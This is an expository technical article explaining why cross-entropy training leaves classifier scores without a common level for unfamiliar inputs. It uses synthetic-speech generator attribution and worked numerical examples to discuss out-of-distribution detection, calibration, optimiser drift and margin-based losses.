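# Why cross-entropy training leaves unfamiliar inputs with uncalibrated scores, and what margin-based proxy losses change

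## Scores, thresholds and inputs of an unknown kind

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks that compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, usually softmax cross-entropy, which rewards the network for scoring the right class above the others. This loss has no term for inputs that belong to none of the classes, although systems in use meet such inputs all the time. Detecting them is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or open-set recognition. Some researchers have tried to make this easier by changing the loss so that a score must exceed a fixed threshold as well as the scores of the other classes. One family of such losses is margin-based proxy losses, which compare each input with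 a learned vector for each class.

In audio forensics, investigators often want to know which text-to-speech system produced a fake recording. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained a network on English speech from 44 families of generator. It identified the correct family for about 99% of new recordings from those families. They then tested it on recordings from 11 families that were absent from training. The network attributed 99.7% of the recordings from one unseen generator, Veena, to a single known class, a fine-tuned version of the generator Orpheus. The system had a rule for labeling recordings "unknown", with a threshold chosen on held-out data, but the rule caught only 2.4% of the Veena recordings. It caught 94.2% of those from another unseen generator, MiniCPM-o, which the network had spread over many classes.

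The loss may not be the only cause of the Veena result. Veena and Orpheus build on the same Llama 3B language model, so any method may have difficulty telling their output apart. Similarly, the classifiers in *HISPASpoof* (2025), a study of Spanish synthetic speech, often labelled speech from unseen generators as XTTS-v2, probably because one of those generators was XTTS-v1.

To name the generator of a recording, the system only needs to find the highest of that recording's scores, whether it is 9 or 0.9. Rejecting a recording as "none of these" requires comparing its scores with something outside the recording, usually a threshold fixed in advance for all recordings. Such a threshold works only if a given score means roughly the same thing from one recording to the next.

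### From an embedding to a loss

A network first turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Each class has its own arrow in the same space. Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) point out in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* that the last layer of an ordinary classifier already provides these class arrows, because each of its weight vectors acts as a proxy for a class.

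Suppose the space has two dimensions, the embedding of some recording is (3, 4), and there are three known generators, A, B and C.

| Class | Class vector | Logit | Cosine similarity | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The logit is the inner product of the two arrows, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Many classifiers also add a constant for each class. The logit has no upper or lower limit. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both arrows, here 5 and 1, so it depends only on the angle between them. It ranges from −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions to 1 for arrows that point the same way (Mohan, Jawade and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Metric Learning for Computer Vision*). If the embedding were twice as long, (6,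 8), the logits would double to 8, 6 and 0, but the cosines would not change. In what follows, "scores" can mean either logits or cosines.

Softmax turns scores into shares. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the shares are positive and sum to one. Cross-entropy is then minus the logarithm of the true class's share. With *s* for the scores and *y* for the true class,

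$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If the recording came from A, its positive score is 4, its negative scores are 3 and 0, and the loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. If it came from B, the loss is 1.33, and a training step will raise B's score and lower the other two. Raw cosines work poorly in this formula because even 0.8, 0.6 and 0 give nearly equal shares of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so systems that train on cosines usually multiply them by a constant first.

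The shares sum to one for every input, which leaves no share for "none of these", and adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the shares unchanged. A system therefore needs an extra step to reject inputs. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces recordings to speech generators and performs this step first. It computes the cosine between a recording's embedding and one learned vector per generator, derives from these cosines a measure of how unfamiliar the recording looks, and flags the recording as unknown if the measure exceeds a threshold. It assigns each remaining recording to the generator with the highest cosine.

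### What "negative" can mean

During training, a recording from Orpheus is a positive example for the Orpheus class and a negative example for every other class. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call the classes in the training set "known known classes" and note that each supplies negatives for the rest. Each of these negative examples therefore has a correct class in the training set.

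An input from an unseen class belongs to none of the classes the model scores, so all of its scores are negative scores and would ideally be low. The Veena recordings are inputs of this kind. They are English speech from a modern generator, and they resemble the training data in nearly everything but their source. Geng and colleagues call such classes "unknown unknown classes", about which the training data contain no information.

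Authors also use "negatives" for inputs unlike any training data, such as static fed to a speech model or a brick texture fed to an animal classifier. These too belong to no class, but they also differ from the training data in style or subject. The usual terms are near-OOD for inputs that resemble the training data and far-OOD for those that do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors, defines a near-OOD dataset as one that differs from the training data only in its classes, and a far-OOD dataset as one that also differs in its domain. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, other object photographs are near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD.

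Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found it hard to separate near-OOD from far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much, and sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. A poor near-OOD result on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how near-OOD is defined. They also treat unfamiliar-looking images of known classes as a separate case, which a poorly designed detector gets wrong. A blurry photograph of a dog may look unlike anything in training, but a good system should still classify it as a dog.

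In ordinary cross-entropy training, the only negatives are the wrong classes for each input. Every training input has a right class, so the network never receives an example for which all scores should be low. Some methods add such examples, such as background images, but these cover only what somebody thought to collect. If inputs from an unseen class still get low scores, that is a by-product of learning to tell the known classes apart.

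This limits what a threshold can achieve. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier's features or logits detect unusual features or unconfident predictions, and that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. A muffled recording from a known generator can score low, and a clean one from Veena can score high. The paper calls these errors irreducible for such detectors, which seems right as long as the features stay fixed. Training with a different loss changes the features, so the argument does not settle whether doing so could reduce the errors.

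### What "calibrated" can mean

In most of the literature, calibration concerns probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Confidence here is the softmax probability of the top class. The definition assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and it is of little use when they don't. If a recording comes from a generator that was not in the training data, every class the classifier can choose is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

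A calibrated score level is a different property. It means that the same score has the same meaning for every input and class, so one threshold works for all of them. *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two properties for image search. Pairs of T-shirts may typically have higher or lower similarity scores than pairs of coats, so a threshold that suits coats can return many wrong T-shirts. A clothing shop's image search needs one threshold that gives similar error rates for both garments. A threshold can do this even if a similarity of 0.7 doesn't correspond to a 70% chance of a match.

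A model can have calibrated probabilities without a reliable threshold on its raw scores, and vice versa. Suppose two recordings have logits 9, 7, 5 and 3, 1, −1. Softmax assigns the top class a probability of 0.87 in both cases. If the network is right in 87% of such cases, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, even though the top logits differ by 6. Conversely, a system might keep the cosines of all its positive pairs above 0.5 and those of all its negative pairs below it, making 0.5 an excellent threshold, without any of those cosines being a probability.

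Temperature scaling, the standard repair for probabilities, doesn't help with score levels either. It divides all logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy. It also preserves the order of the winning logits across inputs, so if no threshold on the logits could separate known from unknown recordings before the division, none can afterwards.

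### Measuring order and measuring rejection

The following scores are invented. Three recordings come from the known generators and two from generators the model has never been trained on.

| Recording | Score with A | Score with B | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from A | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, from B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, from C | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, unseen generator | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 5, unseen generator | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

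Ranking accuracy is how often the right class comes first. Classification papers call it top-1 accuracy, and search papers report its counterpart, recall at 1. Ranking accuracy is perfect here, because each known recording scores highest with its own generator. But no threshold on the highest score does an acceptable job of rejection. Accepting recording 3 requires a threshold of 3 or below, which also accepts recording 4. Rejecting recording 4 requires a threshold above 6, which also rejects recordings 2 and 3.

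Li, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification*, measured this gap on real data. They count an input as uniformly classified if its positive score is above a common threshold and all its negative scores are at or below it, and they choose the threshold that makes the count largest. In the invented example, any threshold from 2 up to 3 is best and works for two of the three known recordings. On ImageNet, a standard network (ResNet50) trained with softmax cross-entropy ranked the right class first for 76.7% of images, but the best common threshold worked for only 34.5%. The test is strict, since one high score among the 999 wrong classes is enough to fail an image, and it includes no unseen classes. It does show that a network can rank classes well without keeping right-class and wrong-class scores on opposite sides of a common threshold.

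Two measures of rejection are common in the literature. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn known input gets a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD input, with ties counting half. In the example, the known recording has the higher top score in four of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, favoured AUROC because it requires no choice of threshold. For the same reason, AUROC can be high even when the scores are badly wrong if read as probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher.

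FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, does fix a threshold, but papers differ on which group counts as positive. (This "positive" is unrelated to the sign of a score.) Under one convention, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass, and FPR95 is the proportion of OOD inputs that also pass. Under the other, the evaluator sets it to flag 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the proportion of known inputs that are also flagged. The example has so few recordings that 95% of either group means the whole group, so FPR95 is 50% under the first convention and 67% under the second.

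Papers differ on whether they treat the known group or the OOD group as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues complain in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that papers cite one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an influential early paper, treats the known group as positive, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. OpenOOD v1.5 and Neamtu and colleagues treat the OOD group as positive. Lower figures are better under both conventions, but figures from one are not comparable with figures from the other.

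All these measures depend on which number the detector takes from the model, and the highest score is only one option. In the table, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores is 2 for every known recording and at most 1 for the unseen ones, so a threshold of 1.5 on the gap separates them perfectly. Negroni and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the gap worked far better than the highest similarity, and they used it for their rejection rule. They attribute this to speech from an unknown generator tending to match several known classes weakly, but Veena matched one class strongly. If recording 4 had scored 6, 3 and 1, its gap of 3 would have exceeded that of every known recording, and the rule would have accepted it before any of them.

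## Why cross-entropy fixes score differences and not score levels

In the invented example, the highest score was a poor guide to whether a recording was familiar, because some recordings scored high with every class and others scored low with every class. Softmax cross-entropy does nothing to correct this. The reason is easiest to see after splitting the logarithm in the loss:

$$L = -s_y + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

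The first term falls as the true class's score rises. The second term, the log-sum-exp, behaves like a soft maximum. It is always a little above the highest score, and the gap is tiny when one score is much higher than the rest.

Suppose a recording from generator A has scores of 9, 2 and 1. Its log-sum-exp is 9.00125, so its loss is 0.00125, which is nearly perfect. Another recording from A has scores of −1, −8 and −9. Its log-sum-exp is −0.99875, and its loss is again 0.00125. The second set of scores is the first set minus 10. In general, adding a constant *c* to all of an input's scores multiplies every exponential by *e*<sup>*c*</sup>, which adds *c* to the log-sum-exp, and the first term cancels it:

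$$-(s_y + c) + \log \sum_k e^{s_k + c} = -s_y - c + c + \log \sum_k e^{s_k} = L$$

This property is called shift invariance. A system with a threshold of 0 would accept the first recording and reject the second, even though both have the same loss.

Conversely, *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on language models that choose software tools, includes a short proof that two sets of scores give the same softmax shares only if they differ by a single constant. The shares therefore determine every difference between an input's scores, but not their common level. That level can differ from input to input, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out. In their work on uniform classification, Li and colleagues describe the outcome as a separate threshold for each input. No single threshold separates right from wrong answers for both recordings, because the first needs a threshold between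 2 and 9 and the second needs one between −8 and −1.

### Gradients that cancel

The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises. A training step moves the score the other way. With *p* for the softmax shares, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every wrong class } k$$

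The shares sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero. *The Z-loss* (2016) interprets this as competition between the classes.

The recording with logits 4, 3 and 0 had shares of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If it came from B, the gradients are 0.72, −0.73 and 0.01. If the scores could move freely, a step of size 1 would change them to 3.28, 3.73 and −0.01. B gains what A and C lose, so the average stays at 2.33. The loss also has no curvature when all three scores shift by the same amount, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows, so second derivatives give an optimiser no further information about the level.

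The same cancellation leaves different inputs at different score levels. A recording with logits of 9, 7 and 5 has the same shares as one with logits of 3, 1 and −1, so both get the same gradients. Li and colleagues say this is why cross-entropy does not easily bring the positive scores of a class to a uniformly high level.

In a real network, each training step changes weights that affect every input, so an input's average score can rise or fall as a side effect. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Rewards as Labels* when training language models to solve mathematics problems. A softmax loss compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them could widen even while both fell. They added a constant score of 0 to the comparison, so that the loss pushes the scores of correct answers above 0 and those of incorrect answers below it.

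### What sets the level instead

Write *h* for the embedding, *w*<sub>*k*</sub> for the class vectors and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> for the constants, called biases, that many classifiers add to the logits. Averaging an input's logits over the classes gives

$$\bar{s} = \bar{w} \cdot h + \bar{b}$$

where the bars mark averages over the classes. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this identity, without the biases, for language models. A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An input's score level therefore depends on its embedding, the average class vector and the average bias.

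Plain gradient descent doesn't change the average class vector or the average bias. On each training example, the gradient for a class vector is that class's score gradient times the embedding. The score gradients sum to zero across classes, so the changes to the class vectors cancel, and so do the changes to the biases. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, notes that this holds for every batch of examples. The average class vector is usually small, because most networks start from random weights centred on zero, and the average of a thousand such vectors is about one thirtieth as long as a single one.

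Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The gradients never add anything back to the sum, so it shrinks towards zero. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, 37% of the original sum remains after 20,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derived this shrinkage as the counterpart of a conservation law in physics and tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs with several strengths of weight decay. The sums of the last-layer weights followed the predicted exponential curves almost exactly, although the prediction uses no information about the photographs.

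A zero sum is also where the loss has its minimum under idealised conditions. Li and colleagues consider equally large classes, enough dimensions, and a penalty on the size of both weights and embeddings. They treat the embeddings as free variables, without a network to produce them. At the minimum, the class vectors point as far apart as possible, like arrows from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, and they sum to zero. In networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, positive scores without the biases settled near 5.64 and negative scores near −0.63. One positive score and nine negative ones add up to −0.03. (The biases mostly stayed near their initial values unless they had a decay of their own.)

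### Optimisers that let the level drift

Many networks, including most language models, train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which do not preserve the sum. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example above, the biases of A, B and C had gradients of 0.72, −0.73 and 0.01. Adam's first step moves each bias by the full learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, so C's bias moves as far as the other two despite its much smaller gradient. The biases of A and C fall and B's rises, so their average falls by a third of the learning rate.

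*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identified this division as the cause of a shared shift that researchers had observed in language models' class vectors. Kar then compared twelve optimisers on a small softmax classifier with 512 classes. After 300 steps, six of them, including gradient descent with momentum and the newer method Muon, had changed the average class vector by no more than rounding error. Adam, Lion and four others had moved it by 0.36 to 1.4. A quarter of the classes never occurred in the training data, and such imbalance contributes to drift. When classes are equally common, Adam scales their gradients more evenly, so the drift should be weaker.

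In language models, the score level can drift far during training. When Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters, the average score diverged at high learning rates, and weight decay reduced this only slightly. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) report that the scores of a 28-million-parameter model grew throughout long training with AdamW, with its weight decay set to zero, at every numerical precision they tried. Training still remained stable with 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer, but it eventually collapsed with 16-bit arithmetic.

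The collapse came from rounding. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every class's score changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, but computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one score of 128.5 and ten scores of 128. The top class should get a probability of 0.142, but if 128.5 rounds to 128, it gets 0.091. With smaller scores, the same difference of 0.5 would not have been lost to rounding.

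Developers of language models therefore often add a penalty called z-loss, which is proportional to the square of the log-sum-exp and unrelated to the loss in the 2016 paper. The penalty breaks shift invariance and gives the scores a preferred level, where the log-sum-exp is zero. At that level, each score equals the logarithm of its class's share, so the score of a confidently predicted class is just below 0 and the other scores are lower. Developers use the penalty for numerical stability, and it applies only to training inputs, but it shows that a small change to the loss can give scores a fixed reference point.

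Developers can also change the score level of a finished model without affecting its predictions. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtracted a multiple of the average class vector from every class vector in several released language models before compressing the last layer. For Phi-4-mini, the best multiple was 4, which replaces the average class vector with −3 times itself. Before compression, the subtraction left the predictions of models with an ordinary softmax layer unchanged to within rounding error, but a threshold on such a model's raw scores would have to be recalculated from scratch.

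### Scores that sum to zero

Suppose that the class vectors and biases both sum to zero, as plain gradient descent with enough weight decay roughly ensures when the decay also covers the biases. Then for any embedding *h*,

$$\sum_k s_k = \Big(\sum_k w_k\Big) \cdot h + \sum_k b_k = 0$$

The scores sum to zero whether the embedding comes from a known generator, from Veena or from static. At least one class therefore always scores zero or higher, so a rule that rejected only inputs with all scores below zero would reject nothing.

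A higher threshold can still work. With positive scores near 5.64, as in the MNIST networks, a threshold of 3 would reject an unfamiliar input whose ten scores were all close to zero. But the top score in such a model no longer gives separate information about the level. Because the average is always zero, the top score equals its lead over the average, which is another difference between scores of the same input. That difference can be large for an unseen input that resembles one class much more than the others.

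The zero sum comes from the starting weights and the optimiser; the loss does not require it. Adding the same vector *u* to every class vector adds *u* · *h* to every score of an input with embedding *h*. If familiar and unfamiliar embeddings differed along some direction, one could choose *u* to raise the scores of familiar inputs and lower those of unfamiliar ones. But the cross-entropy loss would be the same with or without *u*, so training would not favour adding it, and weight decay would gradually remove it.

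### Cosines leave the level open too

A model trained with cross-entropy can give unrelated items almost any cosine similarity if all its vectors share a component. So although cosine similarities are bounded, a value of 0 does not reliably mean "unrelated".

Take embeddings and class vectors of length one. Shrink each of them by a factor of √(1 − *a*), and add one new coordinate with the value √*a* to all of them. The squared length of each vector is still (1 − *a*) + *a* = 1. The new coordinate contributes √*a* × √*a* = *a* to every inner product, and the old coordinates contribute 1 − *a* times what they did before:

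$$\cos_{\text{new}} = a + (1 - a)\cos_{\text{old}}$$

The term *a* is the same for every class, so shift invariance removes it from the loss. The factor 1 − *a* shrinks the differences between the cosines, which does change the loss. But training divides the cosines by a "temperature", the inverse of the usual multiplier, so multiplying the temperature by 1 − *a* restores the original differences and exactly the original loss.

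With *a* = 0.6 and the cosines from the earlier example, the calculation goes as follows.

| Class | Old cosine | Old cosine × 10 | New cosine | New cosine × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 8 | 0.92 | 23 |
| B | 0.6 | 6 | 0.84 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 15 |

The temperature has fallen from 0.1 to 0.04. Every scaled score has risen by 15, which leaves the shares unchanged. An unrelated item now has a cosine of 0.6, and vectors that used to point in opposite directions now have a cosine of 0.2.

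Shared components arise in practice, at least in models trained on inner products. In language model runs prone to divergence, Stollenwerk and colleagues found that the class vectors lay around a common centre far from zero and the embeddings were aligned with that centre. All tokens then had roughly the same non-zero cosine with an embedding.

If every vector has the same shared component, it does no harm to a threshold chosen afterwards. A threshold of 0.5 on the old cosines becomes 0.8 on the new ones and accepts exactly the same inputs. Trouble starts when the component differs between inputs. Suppose that there are 100 classes, that the class vectors all have *a* = 0.6, and that the multiplier is 64. One input also has a shared component of 0.6. It matches its own class perfectly and is otherwise unrelated to the other 99, so its positive score is 1 and its negative scores are 0.6. A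 second input has a shared component of only 0.3. Its cosine with its own class would be 0.3 without the shared component, and its cosines with the others would be 0. Its positive score is

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.4} \times 0.3 \approx 0.58$$

and its negative scores are 0.42. The second input's positive score is below the first input's negative scores, so no common threshold suits both. Yet the loss is about 0.004 for the second input and practically zero for the first. (The same can happen from one search query to the next.)

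A fixed temperature limits this freedom somewhat, because a large shared component narrows the range of the cosines, and the loss rises if the gaps between them are too small. In the example, however, a gap of 0.16 was enough for a loss near zero, because the multiplier turned it into a gap of 10. The conserved sum holds for plain class vectors but not with cosines, because each gradient then passes through the step that normalises the vector's length, and the changes to the class vectors no longer cancel.

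### The push on negative scores fades

Training does not keep pushing every negative score down. If it did, all negative scores might end up low, whatever level they started from, and shift invariance would matter less. The push on a negative score equals its class's softmax share, which depends on how far the score lies below the positive score. The following figures are for two classes.

| Positive score | Negative score | Downward push on the negative score |
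|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.0067 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.000045 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.000045 |

A negative score of 100 gets no more of a push than a negative score of 2, provided that the positive score is 10 higher in both cases. With more classes, the total push on all negative scores depends on the lead *m* of the positive score over the log-sum-exp of the negative ones. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write it as

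$$1 - p_y = \frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

When the positive score's lead *m* is large, the downward push on the negative score is close to *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, so each additional unit of lead divides it by about 2.7. The upward push on the positive score is always the same size.

In practice, rounding disturbs this balance. Barron and colleagues show that in standard software the gradient on the positive score becomes exactly zero once its lead passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in a common 16-bit format. The gradients on the negative scores stay nonzero, which leaves a small net downward push. With plain gradient descent and 32-bit arithmetic, this push would be negligible, at less than one ten-millionth. Adam can turn it into sudden jumps because it divides by running averages that shrink along with the gradients. In one test on modular arithmetic, such a jump cut test accuracy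 from 61% to 23%, while a network with corrected software reached 85%.

Adam also weakens the fading. Under plain gradient descent, the push on a token's score is proportional to its share, as Kar notes, so it fades as the share falls. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studies language models that continue training on new text in which some tokens never occur. The class vectors of the missing tokens get only small pushes, but in a consistent direction, and Adam enlarges these into steps nearly as large as the learning rate.

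Negative scores can therefore fall much further under Adam than the table suggests, but Adam still does not bring them to a common level. It computes its steps from the gradients, which are the same whether an input's scores are centred on 100 or on 0. Barron and colleagues found that even the final size of the lead can depend on an optimiser setting. With weight decay, the lead levelled off near 18 at Adam's default value for a small constant that prevents division by zero, but it kept growing without weight decay.

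Suppose two recordings come from different known generators. The first has a positive score of 17 and negative scores of 7 and 5. The second has a positive score of 3 and negative scores of −7 and −9. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005 for each. No common threshold works for both, because it would have to be at least 7 to exclude the first recording's wrong classes and below 3 to accept the second recording's right one. If the scores could move freely under plain gradient descent with steps of size 1, lowering the 7 to 3 would take about 190 million steps, because the gradient starts tiny and shrinks as the gap between the positive and negative scores grows. Mismatches like this help explain why ResNet50, trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy, ranked the right class first far more often than any common threshold separated the right class from the wrong ones.

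## How cross-entropy models score inputs unlike their training data

Cross-entropy training adjusts a network's scores only on training inputs. The network scores recordings from an unseen generator with formulas it learned from other recordings, and training never tests those formulas on the new generator's output. A theorem shows that many networks become almost fully confident on inputs far enough from their training data. In experiments, however, unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower scores than familiar ones. Both can be true because the theorem concerns extreme inputs, while the experiments mostly use ordinary photographs.

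### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the theorem for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network's other steps are mostly weighted sums. As long as the same units stay active, the network therefore follows one linear formula, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The formula changes when a unit switches on or off. The inputs that share a formula form a region with flat sides, and the number of regions is finite.

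Now take an input *x* and multiply all its values by a growing number *α*. The input moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the logit of class *k* is a straight line in *α*:

$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

Here *v*<sub>*k*</sub> and *a*<sub>*k*</sub> are the weights and the constant for class *k* in that region. If no two classes have identical weights there, one class has the steepest slope for almost every direction *x*. Call it class *m*. Its softmax share is

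$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{\alpha\,(v_k - v_m)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_m}}$$

The factor that multiplies *α* is negative in every exponent, so every exponential shrinks towards zero and the share tends to one.

Suppose the logits of generators A, B and C along some ray are 2*α*, 1.5*α* + 1 and 0. At *α* = 1, B leads with a share of 0.59. A overtakes B at *α* = 2, and its share reaches 0.98 at *α* = 10 and 0.9999 at *α* = 20, even if the input resembles nothing from A. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays this rise, and Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option would detect such inputs.

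The proof covers the differences between logits but not their absolute values, so all the logits could fall towards minus infinity, as long as one falls more slowly than the rest. But if a network's logits sum to zero for every input, their slopes must also sum to zero. Plain gradient descent with enough weight decay tends to produce such networks. The largest slope is then positive, so the top logit grows without limit, and a threshold on it would also accept the input.

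This behaviour comes more from the architecture than from the loss. A ReLU network that meets the theorem's condition behaves this way whatever loss it was trained with. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network trained with cross-entropy instead gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from all the training examples. Its logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on those examples, so where the bumps vanish, every logit is close to zero.

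The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images. So scaling up noise this way can produce overconfidence on valid images, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

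Real photographs gave milder results. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with other classes. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from either set was about 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the SVHN images. When the researchers added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them, its average confidence fell to 33% on SVHN but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100.

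With cosine scores computed from a ReLU network's embedding, confidence along a ray generally levels off instead of tending to one. The embedding also eventually becomes a linear function of *α*, but its direction generally converges, and so do its cosines with the class vectors. Confidence can still level off at a very high value. With 100 classes and a multiplier of 64, a top cosine of 0.4 and 99 others of 0.2 give the top class a softmax probability of 0.9997. A cosine of 0.4 is low for a match, however, so a threshold on the cosine itself might reject an input that softmax scores as nearly certain.

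### Why unfamiliar inputs often score lower

Apart from the bias, a logit is proportional to the length of the embedding, so short embeddings produce small logits. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the embeddings of test images from all ten. Embeddings of known and unseen classes were similar in length at the start of training, but those of known classes grew much longer than those of unseen ones.

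Their explanation follows from the loss. If all of an input's logits are multiplied by *λ*, which is what stretching its embedding does when there are no biases, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=1} = \sum_k p_k s_k - s_y$$

Lengthening an embedding lowers the loss when the true class's score is above the average of all scores, weighted by their shares. For the recording with logits 4, 3 and 0, that average is 3.68, so a longer embedding lowers the loss if the recording came from A, which scored 4, and a shorter one does if it came from B, which scored 3. Training therefore lengthens the embeddings of inputs the network classifies easily and can shorten those of inputs it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network tends to treat images from unseen classes like difficult training images, and so gives them short embeddings too. The loss does not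 enforce this similarity, which is an observation about how networks generalise.

In practice, networks that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unseen ones. Across the standard benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for unseen ones. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. In a test with 20 known classes from Tiny ImageNet, longer training, stronger image augmentation and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.70 to 0.83. Papers on new methods had been comparing their results on this test with a cross-entropy baseline of 0.58, which came from networks trained for only 30 epochs (passes through the data). Part of the reported progress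 was therefore probably due to a weak baseline.

Another way to think about short embeddings is to treat each coordinate as a detector for some pattern, such as fur or a wheel. A class's logit sums the outputs of the detectors that count towards that class. An object of an unseen kind activates fewer detectors, so every logit stays low. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the familiarity hypothesis and says that existing open-set methods depend on it. If the hypothesis is right, a low top logit indicates that familiar patterns are missing, not that new ones are present.

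A dog half hidden behind a sofa shows fewer familiar patterns, so the system may wrongly reject it as unknown. A picture of a dog next to an unknown animal has all the patterns of a dog, so the system will probably accept it. A new class that shares most of its patterns with a known one will also score high, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Veena, which the attribution system confused with Orpheus, may be an example in audio. Vaze and colleagues measured the effect on bird species and found an AUROC of 0.88 for unseen species that differed clearly from the known ones, and 0.79 for species that shared more features with them, such as bill shape.

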